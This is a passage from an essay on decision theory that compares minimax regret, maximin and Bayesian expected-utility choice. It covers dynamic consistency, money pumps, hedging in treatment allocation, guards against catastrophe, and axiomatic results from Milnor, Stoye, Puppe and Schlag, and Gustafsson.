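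There is a reason to count forgone options: as Halpern and Leung point out, people do consider lost opportunities, for example when they compare a new job with what another career might have offered. But if regret measures how much someone loses by not knowing the true state, it seems that forgone options shouldn't count. On the second morning, learning that the exam will be hard could gain the student at most 3, because she can no longer study on both days. Including the lost plan makes her consistent, but the regret she minimizes then no longer measures what she loses through her present ignorance.

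Hayashi proves that a regret-based chooser who excludes forgone options and is always dynamically consistent must maximize expected utility in every period after the first, or from the start if the first period ends without new information. The proof uses the independence condition, since a consistent chooser's preferences must not depend on unchosen options when earlier steps can remove any of them.

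A chooser who accepts that inconsistency may arise can still plan around it. Hayashi describes a *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts their own later choices and treats them as fixed. A sophisticated student knows that if she plays today, she will play tomorrow too. With the numbers above, her largest regret is 8 if she studies on both days and 9 if she plays on both, so she studies today. She avoids making a plan she would later break, but gives up the plan she liked best, which was to play today and study tomorrow.

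### What new information changes

Even when forgone options stay in the comparison, a chooser who learns something along the way can still reverse her preference. Halpern and Leung give a second version of the exam story, in which the exam may also be long or short and the student's beliefs consist of two probability distributions with different weights. At first she prefers the plan to play on the first day and study on the second. After the first day she finds out whether the exam is hard or easy, and either way she then prefers to play on the second day.

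Minimax regret without probabilities is safer in this respect. Suppose each state determines what the chooser will learn and what each plan will yield, the standard of comparison stays the same, and the chooser doesn't randomise. After each possible piece of news, the chooser can take the continuation with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret of the whole plan is then the largest of these values, and no other plan with the same first step can have a smaller maximum regret. So at least one of the best plans remains best whatever the chooser learns.

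This argument fails when chance operates within a state, as it does in statistics. For example, the state may be the true success rates of two treatments, which can produce many different sets of data. A plan's expected regret in a state is an average over those sets, so a plan can have low regret on average and still lead to a strange choice for particular data.

Lim and Park illustrate this with a trial in which a fair coin assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment. One minimax regret plan adds the successes of the new treatment to the failures of the old one, and chooses the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of patients. Suppose the old treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, just under half of 1,100, so the plan chooses the old treatment even though its observed success rate is 55% and the new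 one's is 99%.

After seeing the data, a Bayesian could agree with this choice only if they held very odd beliefs. Lim and Park show that every worst-case prior for this problem assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, so no data can change that belief, including the observed difference of 44 points.

A fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, but smaller imbalances can have the same effect. Lim and Park looked at an experiment in Saudi Arabia in which researchers told some men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who were told signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who were not. The minimax regret plan withholds the information because the 7 told men who signed their wives up and the 15 untold men who did not add up to 22, less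 than half of the 46 men. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups where the plan withholds the information although a conventional test favours giving it, 16 of them only at the looser 10% significance level. The subgroups overlap and Lim and Park examined many of them, so this count does not estimate how often the problem occurs.

### How general the problem is

Other decision rules share minimax regret's trouble with new information. Epstein and Le Breton (1993) proved in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* that, given a few standard axioms, only Bayesian beliefs avoid these preference reversals. This result affects most rules for choosing without a single set of probabilities, including those that judge an option by its worst expected utility over a range of probabilities. Galanis (2019) states in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that preferences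 that respond to ambiguity must violate either consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

However, Epstein and Schneider (2003) showed that a worst-case chooser with a range of probabilities can remain consistent if the range is *rectangular*. A range is rectangular if it contains every combination of its probabilities for the news and its beliefs about what follows each piece of news. Halpern and Leung prove a similar result for expected regret, with forgone options included, but remark that real problems often don't meet the condition. Epstein and Le Breton's theorem doesn't rule this out, because expected regret violates one of its axioms, which is roughly that the size of the prizes should not affect which of two events someone would rather bet on.

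Dynamic inconsistency can also expose a chooser to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2012) shows that in his setting a chooser is dynamically consistent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. He also shows that someone who rarely departs from Bayesian updating is open only to small losses.

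### A form of minimax regret that survives the data

Lim and Park propose a version of minimax regret that is consistent by construction. The chooser first gives a probability to each possible set of data, and decides which range of beliefs about the state to use after seeing it. For each set of data, they find the action whose largest expected regret over that range is smallest. The value of a whole plan is the average of these largest regrets, weighted by the probabilities of the data:

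sum over z of m(z) × [max over q in Q(z) of the expected regret of d(z) under q]

Here z is a set of data, m(z) is its probability, Q(z) is the range of beliefs the chooser will use after seeing z, and d(z) is the planned action. The chooser picks the plan d that minimizes this sum. If every combination of actions is possible, the best plan minimizes each term separately, and each term is what the chooser will want to minimize after seeing z.

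In the treatment example, Q(z) could contain all differences in success rates within a confidence interval around the observed difference. The chooser then gives patients whichever treatment did better in the trial, here the one with the 99% success rate.

Lim and Park also prove that choosers satisfy a certain set of axioms if and only if they follow this rule. Under one of these axioms, a choice between two actions for one set of data must not depend on what the plan recommends for other data. Ordinary minimax regret violates this axiom because a plan's performance on other data affects its expected regret in each state.

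To get this consistency, the chooser gives up part of what made minimax regret attractive. Lim and Park call their approach "semi-Bayesian" because it needs probabilities for the data. These probabilities don't affect the final action if every plan is possible, but they can if some plans are not. The chooser also has to set the ranges of beliefs, for example by choosing a confidence level. And the rule no longer guarantees that the largest expected regret over all states, as judged before the data arrive, is as small as possible.

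The new rule also doesn't solve the problem of forgone options. The student in the first exam story receives no data. If she considers every probability of a hard exam possible, the rule reduces to ordinary minimax regret, and she still abandons her plan.

### Choosing a whole plan in advance

Someone who chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it can avoid the money pump. In the version with three offers, a plan can lead to one of four results: C with no fee (largest regret 2.75), B less 0.25 (2.75), A less 0.5 (3.5), or C less 0.75 (3.5). Minimax regret therefore allows the chooser to keep C or to swap once, but not to pay for three swaps. More generally, minimax regret never selects a plan that gives less than another in every state.

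This reply assumes that the chooser knows which offers may come. An unexpected trader creates a new option set that the plan doesn't cover. If the chooser recomputes regret for each surprise offer, the money pump works as before.

It also assumes that the chooser will carry out the plan, even when the same rule, applied to the remaining options, recommends something else. Lim and Park note that people often don't. A drug regulator may publish its conditions for approval and then reject a drug that meets them all, and researchers may promise one method of analysis and switch to another when the estimate is too noisy. The student could defend keeping to her plan by saying that she still judges it against everything she could have done at the start. But this means counting forgone options, which a consequentialist rejects. Commitment also protects only against a sure loss. In the treatment example,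 it requires the chooser to give patients the treatment with the 55% success rate.

An agent that runs a fixed policy automatically meets the requirement to carry out the plan, because its policy already determines what it does after every observation and it doesn't recompute regret when some options are no longer available. The designers still have to include the situations it will meet among the training levels, and every further training run with different policies or levels is a new choice.

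## Whether minimax regret is too cautious or not cautious enough

An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance avoids the money pump, but minimax regret still evaluates that policy only by its largest regret. Critics call this conservative, by which they may mean that a very improbable state can determine the choice, that the rule favours hedges, or that it considers only the worst case. For safety, the opposite worry is that an agent following the rule will risk a terrible loss to avoid missing a slightly larger gain.

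### When a rare state decides

Suppose an agent has two options. Bold yields 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while Careful yields 9 and 2. Bold's largest regret is 2 and Careful's is 1, so minimax regret picks Careful, however rare state 2 is. A Bayesian picks Bold whenever the probability of state 2 is below 1/3. If that probability is one in a thousand, Bold averages 9.99 and Careful about 8.99, so choosing Careful gives up about one unit for protection that is almost never needed. If random choice is allowed, minimax regret still picks Careful with probability 2/3.

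In 1954, Savage gave the example of an even-money bet of five dollars on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to choose a side, as it does for any even-money bet, but Savage presumed that his readers would much rather bet against obsolescence.

Maximin also picks Careful, and would still do so if Careful gave only 3 in state 1, because it compares only the worst results, 2 for Careful and 0 for Bold. Minimax regret would switch to Bold as soon as Careful gave less than 8 in state 1, since Careful's shortfall there would then exceed Bold's shortfall of 2 in state 2. Under minimax regret, the amount a chooser will give up for protection therefore depends on the size of the possible loss but not on its probability.

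Despite the engine bet, Savage found minimax regret acceptable when the smallest achievable maximum regret is small compared with what other options could lose, leaving aside states that are almost impossible to believe. A friend with a broker's tip may recommend something else, and Savage might even suspect that the friend is right. But if his own probabilities are vague, he can answer that his choice will fall short of the best option by at most a small, known amount.

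He expected such cases to be common because observations are often easy to obtain. In one example, two people must place a joint bet on the result of a large vote. One is sure that it went 55% to 45% in favour, and the other is sure of the reverse. If a wrong bet counts as a regret of 1, the lowest regret they can guarantee without data is 0.5. If they bet with the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, this falls to about 0.0008.

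Where data are scarce, a planner can rule out some probabilities without settling on a single one. Anderson and Zachary suggest that a planner might declare an extreme scenario less likely than a central one, and then minimise the largest expected regret over the probabilities that remain. If state 2 has a probability of at most 0.1, Bold's largest expected regret is 0.2 and Careful's is 1, so the planner picks Bold. This removes the problem, but it requires some of the judgement about probabilities that minimax regret was supposed to make unnecessary.

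### Hedging

The charge that minimax regret favours hedges is easiest to assess when the chooser can divide a population between two options. Manski considers a planner who knows only a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the average result of each of two treatments, A and B. If neither is certain to be better, minimax regret gives B to this share of the population:

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

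Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 60% of patients, and treatment B cures between 30% and 90%. Giving everyone A could cure up to 50 percentage points fewer patients than giving everyone B, and giving everyone B could cure up to 30 points fewer than giving everyone A. Minimax regret assigns 62.5% of patients to B and the rest to A, which limits the largest possible shortfall, or regret, to 18.75 points. Maximin assigns everyone to A because its lowest possible cure rate is higher. A Bayesian who considers all values within the bounds equally likely gives everyone B, because its expected cure rate is 60%, compared with 50% for A.

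Manski defends splitting as a form of diversification. The planner makes both possible errors, but each affects fewer people. However, some patients are certain to get the worse treatment, and by the Bayesian's probabilities, the expected cure rate is 3.75 percentage points lower than if everyone got B. A planner who trusts those probabilities has no reason to split, though one who made them up to get an answer might.

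More data do not always remove the hedge. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a government that must judge a policy by its estimated effects in other countries. Suppose the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate. The paper's minimax regret rules then apply the policy to only part of the population for some estimates. If the possible difference is smaller, the rule applies the policy to everyone or to no one.

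With figures based on an earlier empirical study, the possible difference between the two countries is 18.75 and the standard error is 3.9. One optimal rule applies the policy to about 75% of people if the estimate is 9.4, and to everyone if it is above roughly 18.75. A larger foreign trial would not help, because the doubt is about how the two countries differ. Infinitely many rules are optimal, and another applies the policy to only about 90% of people at an estimate of 18.75. For officials who dislike treating only part of a population, Montiel Olea and colleagues identify the optimal rule that hedges least often within a broad class.

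### Looking only at the worst case

Suppose one option has a regret of 3 in a single state and none in 99 others, while another has a regret of 2.9 in all 100. Minimax regret picks the second. This seems perverse even to someone who has no idea how likely the states are.

Savage raised a similar objection to a version of the rule for groups, in which the members' opinions replace the states. He called this version "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one person or nearly everyone holds it. He thought that in practice an investigator would leave out opinions that colleagues agree are absurd.

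But the number of states means little by itself, because someone could split the state "rain" into "rain on a weekday" and "rain at the weekend" without changing anything that matters. One of Milnor's axioms, *column duplication*, therefore requires that adding a copy of an existing state leave the ranking of options unchanged. Maximin and minimax regret both satisfy it. A chooser who wants the 99 states to outweigh the one has to assign each state a weight, and such weights work like probabilities.

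A Bayesian who becomes more and more averse to risk also ends up, in the limit, looking only at the worst case. Anderson and Zachary show this for minimax cost, which is maximin with results expressed as costs. Their Bayesian values a result z at 1 − exp(−kz), where a higher k means more aversion to risk. As k grows, the worst state comes to dominate the average, no matter how small its probability. If state 2 has a one-in-a-thousand probability, this Bayesian picks Bold at k = 0.5 but Careful at k = 1. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* allows intermediate levels of pessimism for regret too, by extending minimax regret to choosers who are less than fully pessimistic.

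### Ultra-pessimism and ignored data

In 1951, Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because in some problems a maximin chooser acts as if completely ignorant, no matter how much relevant evidence is available.

His book illustrates this with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the owner should throw it away, which may be sensible. But suppose the owner can test the ladder for free. Unless the test is perfect, a defective ladder will sometimes pass, so any plan to use the ladder if it passes has an expected payoff below −1 if the ladder is defective. Under maximin, the owner should therefore throw the ladder away whatever the test shows.

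A chooser who uses minimax regret also discards an untested ladder, because the largest regret is 2 for discarding it and 9 for using it. But if the chooser can test the ladder, and the test is wrong only 5% of the time, following the test has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. Both are well below 2, so the chooser follows the test.

Manski derives the same result for medical trials. An old treatment has a known success rate α, and a new one has an unknown success rate β. Researchers give the new treatment to N patients, and n of them recover. A plan d(n) states what share of future patients will get the new treatment after n recoveries. The expected success rate is

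α + (β − α) × E[d(n)]

where E[d(n)] is the average share over all the results the trial might produce. Never using the new treatment gives exactly α. Almost any other plan gives less than α for some value of β below α, because the trial will sometimes make a worse treatment look good. If β could be below α, maximin therefore keeps the old treatment, even if all of a million trial patients recover.

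The regret is (β − α) × (1 − E[d(n)]) if the new treatment is better, and (α − β) × E[d(n)] if it is worse. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains that in both cases regret is the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the loss from doing so.

Suppose α is 0.5 and β could be anything from 0 to 1. Never using the new treatment has a largest regret of 0.5, and deciding by coin toss has 0.25. Trying the new treatment on one patient, and adopting it if that patient recovers, lowers the largest regret to 0.0625. With 100 patients, adopting it if more than half recover lowers the largest regret to below 0.01. The exact minimax regret plan has no simple formula, but Manski reports that it is close to adopting the new treatment if its success rate in the trial is above α. A Bayesian who starts by treating all values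 of β as equally likely does nearly the same, and adopts the new treatment if (n + 1)/(N + 2) is above α.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a more general version of the result for maximin. A maximin chooser can keep the status quo whatever the data, if the status quo's worst possible result is at least as bad in the states where keeping it is right as in the others. If both policies are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically ranks all plans equally and so gives no guidance.

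Minimax regret also has this fault to some degree. Parmigiani found relevant experiments that a minimax-regret chooser would never pay for. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that some experiments of this kind are worthless to a Bayesian too. He adds that in some problems no experiment has value for a maximin chooser, but it is always possible to devise one that a minimax-regret chooser would pay for.

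Manski describes a case, due to Stoye, in which a planner using minimax regret ignores all the data from a trial. Patients differ in something measured on a continuous scale, such as exact blood pressure, and the planner assumes nothing about how the response to treatment varies with it. No trial patient has exactly the same blood pressure as the next patient to be treated, so the trial provides no information about how that patient will respond. The planner can avoid this by assuming that people with similar blood pressure respond similarly. A Bayesian who held the worst-case prior would also ignore the trial.

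### States in which every option does badly

Maximin has another problem when one state is bad whichever option is chosen. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) compares an option that gives 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one with an option that gives 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second, which gains 1 in the bad state but gives up 10 in the good one. Minimax regret picks the first, because its largest regret is 1 instead of 10. If the second option gave 19.5 in the good state, minimax regret would pick it too, because its largest regret would be only 0.5.

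If every option's result in one state falls by the same amount, the best available result there falls by that amount too, so all regrets stay the same. But that state can then become the worst one for every option, in which case maximin compares options only by their results in that state. Anderson and Zachary give an example from British energy planning. In a future where homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country must pay for hydrogen infrastructure regardless of how many power stations it builds, yet that cost would strongly affect a minimax-cost decision about power stations. In training, a maze where the mouse cannot reach the cheese would have the same effect on maximin.

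Savage objected to this on Bayesian grounds. His *sure-thing principle* implies that if two options give the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. If we add a third state in which both of Puppe and Schlag's options give −50, maximin now ranks them equally, while minimax regret still picks the one that gives 20 in the good state.

Puppe and Schlag also question whether Milnor's axioms commit a maximin chooser to this focus on the bad state. His proof needs an axiom that makes the labels of the states irrelevant, but that axiom restricts choices only if some results are possible in more than one state. If every possible result in a recession is worse than every possible result in a boom, a chooser can ignore the recession and still satisfy all the axioms. The axioms for minimax regret have the same gap.

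To compare the rules' average performance, Anderson and Zachary drew random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where each of the six costs was a random number between 0 and 1. Minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.3286 and minimax cost to 0.3429. Both were close to the best possible average of 0.325, which someone would get by knowing that the scenarios were equally likely and minimising expected cost. Picking an option blindly would average 0.5. However, these problems suit rules that treat all scenarios alike, and both rules would compare less well with minimising expected cost if one scenario had a probability of one in a thousand.

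### When a missed gain outweighs a loss

So far, minimax regret looks like the less cautious of the two worst-case rules because it counts a missed gain the same as a loss, but this can also make it reckless.

| Option | Bad state | Good state | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | **0** | 12 |
| Risky | −10 | 12 | −10 | **10** |

Suppose Safe always yields 0, while Risky yields 12 in the good state and −10 in the bad state. Maximin picks Safe because its worst outcome is better. Minimax regret picks Risky because its maximum regret is 10, compared with 12 for Safe. Risky also has the higher expected utility if the probability of the bad state is below 6/11, or about 55%. At a probability of 90%, Risky has an expected utility of −7.8, but minimax regret still picks it. A chooser who can randomise minimises maximum regret by taking Risky with probability 6/11.

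Both numbers could be a million times larger without changing the choice. Because the choice depends on unchosen options, adding a reckless one can also push the chooser towards risk. Suppose Risky gives only 8 in the good state, so that minimax regret picks Safe. Adding Reckless, which gives −30 in the bad state and 25 in the good one, raises Safe's largest regret to 25 and Risky's to 17. Reckless's largest regret is 30, so the chooser switches from Safe to Risky.

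### Ways to guard against catastrophe

One reply is that −10 is the wrong value if the bad outcome is a catastrophe. If the values are based on choices between lotteries, someone who assigns 0, −10 and 12 to these outcomes would accept Risky at a known 50% chance of disaster. If they would refuse, the loss should be larger. At −1,000, Risky's largest regret is 1,000, and minimax regret picks Safe.

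This is correct, but it brings back the problem of the rare state. With a loss of 1,000, a Bayesian accepts Risky if the probability of the bad state is below about 1.2%, whereas minimax regret rules Risky out even if that probability is one in a billion. If the loss from a catastrophe is set at any plausible figure, minimax regret will rule out every option that could cause one, unless choosing an alternative could mean forgoing something equally large.

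Another reply is to add a floor, for example by ruling out any option that can give less than −5, which excludes Risky. The designer also has to decide whether excluded options still count when calculating regret. Suppose Mild gives −2 in the bad state and 1.5 in the good one. If Risky no longer counts, the largest regret is 1.5 for Safe and 2 for Mild, so the rule picks Safe. If Risky still counts, the largest regret is 12 for Safe and 10.5 for Mild, so the rule picks Mild. A floor therefore works better if excluded options are left out of the regret calculation.

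A designer could also apply maximin to catastrophes and minimax regret to everything else. The strict form of this rule fails as maximin did with the ladder. Even a tested ladder can break, so a chooser who first minimises the worst-case chance of injury will never use one.

A tolerance avoids this. Suppose the owner accepts any plan whose chance of injury is at most 1% in every state, and minimises maximum regret among those plans. A single test that is wrong 5% of the time does not meet this limit. If the ladder must pass two independent tests of this kind, the chance of using a defective one falls to 0.25%, which is acceptable, and the largest expected regret is about 0.2. The owner then uses the ladder if it passes both tests. The owner doesn't need to know the probability that the ladder is defective, but must know how often the tests are wrong, which may be unknown for a catastrophe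 that has never happened.

### Worst cases over a range of probabilities

Many defenders of maximin apply it to an option's expected utility over a range of probabilities rather than to bare states. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its standard axioms in 1989. Under one axiom, mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure result should not change which is preferred. Under another, a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2004), in *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information*, derive a similar rule for choosers who dislike imprecise information. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, also uses worst cases over sets of probabilities. It is meant for agents whose world is too complex for any one of their hypotheses to describe fully.

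This version can respond to evidence. If the probability of the bad state is between 0.3 and 0.7, Risky's expected result could be as low as −3.4, so the chooser picks Safe. If further evidence narrows the range to 0.1–0.4, Risky's lowest expected result rises to 3.2, and the chooser picks Risky. Minimising the largest expected regret is less cautious. Over the wider range, the largest expected regret is 8.4 for Safe and 7 for Risky, so the chooser picks Risky even without the further evidence.

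Ignored data remain a problem, though. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers someone who knows how likely an outcome is overall, but not how it relates to an observation they are about to make. Suppose a doctor knows that a drug helps 60% of patients, but not how the result of an available blood test relates to the drug's effect. Giving everyone the drug helps 60% whatever that relation is. Any plan that uses the test could do worse, so the worst-case rule ignores the test. Here that seems reasonable, since the doctor has no idea which test result is a good sign.

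A Bayesian critic can object that the most pessimistic end of the range decides the choice. With a range from 0.05 to 0.6, the chooser refuses Risky, although nearly all of those probabilities favour it. Someone guarding against a catastrophe may want that refusal. But justifying it then requires a reason for ending the range at 0.6 rather than 0.5, and a person who could not settle on one probability may find it just as hard to say where the range should end.

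## What Bayesian choice does differently, and what each rule gives up

A chooser who does settle on one probability for each state no longer has to worry about options they don't take. A line of algebra shows why. For any option a,

sum over s of p(s) × R(a, s) = K − [sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s)]

where K is the average, under the same probabilities, of the best result available in each state. K does not depend on a, so the option with the lowest expected regret is also the one with the highest expected utility. A new option can raise K, but this raises the expected regret of every existing option by the same amount.

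In the earlier example, A gives 5 in both states, B gives 8 and 1, and C gives 12 and 0. If each state has probability 1/2, then without C, K is 6.5 and the expected regrets are 1.5 for A and 2 for B. Adding C raises K to 8.5 and the expected regrets to 3.5 and 4, so A's is still 0.5 lower. But A's largest regret rises from 3 to 7, while B's stays at 4.

### The worst-case prior

The link between minimax regret and the worst-case prior, which holds if the chooser may randomise, has a short proof. An average of regrets cannot exceed the largest regret, and equals it if all the probability is on the worst state. So, as Halpern and Leung point out, minimising the largest regret over states is the same as minimising the largest expected regret over all probability distributions on those states.

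Minimax regret can be described as a game in which the chooser picks a mixture of options and an opponent picks the probabilities of the states to make the expected regret as high as possible. If there are finitely many options and states, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that there is a number V with two properties. The minimax regret mixture keeps expected regret at or below V whatever probabilities the opponent picks, and the opponent's best probabilities, called the worst-case prior, keep it at or above V whatever mixture the chooser picks. No mixture therefore has lower expected regret under the worst-case prior than the minimax regret mixture, which makes it a best choice for a Bayesian who holds that prior.

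Let p be the probability of state 1. With only A and B available, A's expected regret is 3p and B's is 4(1 − p). The smaller of the two is largest at p = 4/7, where they are equal. With C also available, the expected regrets are 7p for A, 4 for B and 5(1 − p) for C. The smallest of the three is largest at p = 5/12, where A and C both have an expected regret of about 2.92.

A Bayesian who started with a probability of 4/7 for state 1 would choose C once it was available, because its expected utility is about 6.9 and A's is 5. The minimax-regret chooser still chooses A with probability 5/12, as if state 1 had become less likely. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) describes Frank Ramsey's method of deducing people's beliefs from their bets. By that method, the chooser's belief about the world changed only because an option was added, which is irrelevant to which state is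 true. This is the Bayesian's version of the charge of incoherence.

A defender can answer that nobody believes the worst-case prior. It is the prior under which the chooser would gain most, on average, from learning the true state before choosing, because that gain equals the smallest achievable expected regret. C makes knowing the state more valuable and changes the prior at which that value is highest. Statisticians use such priors for calculation, and Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, describes dealing with uncertainty about the prior as a search for the least favourable one. This answers the objection that the chooser's beliefs change with the option set, but the choices still depend on that set, which was the original complaint.

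### Milnor's axioms

Other rules also have faults, and Milnor's axioms can be used to compare them. The table covers maximin, minimax regret and *equal-probability choice* (the Laplace rule), which is Bayesian choice with the same probability for every state, because the chooser knows of no reason to think one state more likely than another. *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) states the axioms formally.

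| Axiom | Requirement | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options in a set, without cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Relabelling options or states makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds in a series of problems also holds in the problem they approach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
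| Linearity | Changing the zero or the unit of the scale makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | A coin toss between two equally ranked options ranks at least as high as either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every result in one state makes no difference | **No** | Yes | Yes |
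| Column duplication | Adding a copy of a state makes no difference | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Maximin fails column linearity for the same reason seen earlier with states where every option is bad. For example, adding 10 to the results of both A and B in state 2 makes maximin switch from A to B, while minimax regret still picks A.

No rule can satisfy the whole list. Milnor proved that a rule with ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity must be equal-probability choice, which fails column duplication. A and B illustrate the proof. Add an option T that gives 8.5 in state 1 and 1.5 in state 2, so that T beats B in both. To compare T with A, subtract 5 from both results in state 1 and 1.5 from both in state 2, which column linearity permits. A now gives 0 and 3.5, and T gives 3.5 and 0, so they tie by symmetry. T ranks above B by strong domination, so A does too.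 By row adjunction, A still ranks above B when T is removed. The same steps always favour the option with the higher total, and therefore the higher average under equal probabilities.

### Listing a state twice

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, illustrates column duplication with two options, one giving 8 and 2 in states 1 and 2, and the other giving 1 and 7. If the states are equally likely, the expected utilities are 5 and 4. Splitting state 2 into two states with the same results, and again assigning equal probabilities, changes the expected utilities to 4 and 5, which reverses the choice. The largest regrets are 5 and 7 however often state 2 appears, so minimax regret picks the first option both times. If designers list a training maze twice and average over the list, that maze counts double, but the largest regret over the list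 stays the same.

Maskin thinks column duplication captures complete ignorance better than any other axiom. Someone who knows nothing about the states has no reason to think that one description of them divides the possibilities into equally likely parts and another doesn't.

The objection applies only to probabilities that come from counting states. If a Bayesian gives rain a probability of 0.3 and then divides rain into two states, their probabilities still add up to 0.3 and the choice does not change. Such a Bayesian gives up symmetry instead, because when rain and sunshine have different probabilities, it matters which of them brings the good result.

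### What separates minimax regret from maximin

Stoye (2011) finds that *von Neumann–Morgenstern independence* is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. Under this axiom, a choice should not change because there is some chance that it won't affect the outcome.

Suppose someone must choose between A and B, and a fair coin then decides whether the choice takes effect. If the coin lands tails, it does not, and the person receives 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. With the coin included, A averages 2.5 in state 1 and 12.5 in state 2, while B averages 4 and 10.5. Maximin picked A without the coin but now picks B, because the tails payment makes state 1 the worse state for both options. Minimax regret picks A in both cases. In each state, the tails payment is the same for both options, so it cancels when regret is calculated, and every regret is half of what it was without the coin.

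Puppe and Schlag point out that independence can also be read as a requirement of consistency over time. The maximin chooser prefers B before the toss but would prefer A after seeing heads. Minimax regret avoids this reversal, but not the reversals that arise when earlier options disappear.

Puppe and Schlag's characterisations of maximin and minimax regret show what each rule gives up. Both rules satisfy ordering, symmetry, domination, convexity, continuity and column duplication. Adding full row adjunction and a weak form of independence, which covers only mixtures with a sure result, leaves maximin as the only possible rule. Adding full independence and a weak form of row adjunction instead, which covers only new options that are never strictly the best, leaves only minimax regret. (Puppe and Schlag assume that the possible results in different states overlap.) Stoye finds that the weak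 form of independence is not crucial to maximin, so the contrast depends mainly on the full form. Expected utility satisfies both row adjunction and independence in full, but it needs probabilities.

A critic who rejects minimax regret for violating row adjunction and recommends maximin has therefore chosen one failure over another. Which is worse depends on the problem. Violating row adjunction is serious if rivals can add options to the list, and violating independence is serious if some states are bad whatever one does, because those states can determine the decision.

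### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

A critic could accept all this and reply that maximin at least has only one fault, and that column linearity is easy to give up. Gustafsson's theorem does without column linearity. It concerns choices in which the chooser has no probabilities, and it uses five conditions:

- Row adjunction.
- Column duplication.
- Symmetry, in the limited form that two options tie if they are the only ones available and differ only by exchanging the results of two states, neither of which is more probable than the other.
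- Transitivity.
- Strong dominance, in the sense that an option ranks higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

The last condition is stronger than Milnor's axiom, which applies only to options that are better in every state. The proof uses three options, here called J, K and L, and splits state 2 into 2a and 2b.

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
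| J | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before the division, J gives 2 and 1, and K gives 1 and 2. With only these two available, they tie by symmetry.
2. After the division, they still tie by column duplication.
3. When L becomes available, J and K still tie by row adjunction.
4. If only K and L are available, they differ by exchanging state 1 with state 2b, so they tie by symmetry.
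5. When J is also available, K and L still tie by row adjunction.
6. J ties with K and K ties with L, so J ties with L by transitivity. But L is better than J in state 2a and equal to it elsewhere, so L should rank higher.

No rule for choosing without probabilities can satisfy all five conditions. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* reaches nearly the same contradiction from Hurwicz's axioms. Under those axioms, only an option's best and worst results can matter. J and L have the same best and worst results, so they must tie, and requiring L to rank higher contradicts the axioms. A natural explanation, suggested by a reader of that post, is that someone who refuses to give the states probabilities has no principled way to weigh the results in between.

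Gustafsson defends equal-probability choice. The usual objection is that this rule depends on how one divides up the states. He replies that every plausible rule must depend on this, since the other four conditions are harder to give up. He lists the conditions each rival rule violates. Maximin fails strong dominance, and so does Hurwicz's rule, which ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst results. A refined maximin that breaks ties by the next-worst result fails column duplication. Minimax regret fails both row adjunction and strong dominance. J, K and L each have a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret ranks J level with L.

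By this count minimax regret does worse than maximin, but its second failure can be repaired by using the next-largest regret to break ties and counting states as one if they give identical results for every available option. When J, K and L are all available, no two states are identical. J's regrets, from largest to smallest, are 1, 1 and 0, and those of K and L are 1, 0 and 0, so L ranks above J, as it should. With only J and K available, states 2a and 2b count as one, and the two options tie. The repaired rule meets every condition except row adjunction, which minimax regret already violated, but a small change in the results can now change its ranking abruptly.

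Gustafsson considers a similar treatment of states for equal-probability choice and rejects it because it violates row adjunction. He suggests distinguishing two states whenever some *possible* option, available or not, would have different results in them. But he concedes this would probably make the number of states extremely large, and he leaves the problem open.

The theorem therefore refutes the claim that minimax regret is uniquely defective among rules that use no probabilities. It doesn't show that the rules' defects are equally serious, and it doesn't apply to a Bayesian who starts with probabilities for the states. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 1/2, and states 2a and 2b have 1/4 each. The fourth step then fails because states 1 and 2b are not equally probable. L has an expected utility of 1.75, J and K each have 1.5, and all five conditions hold.

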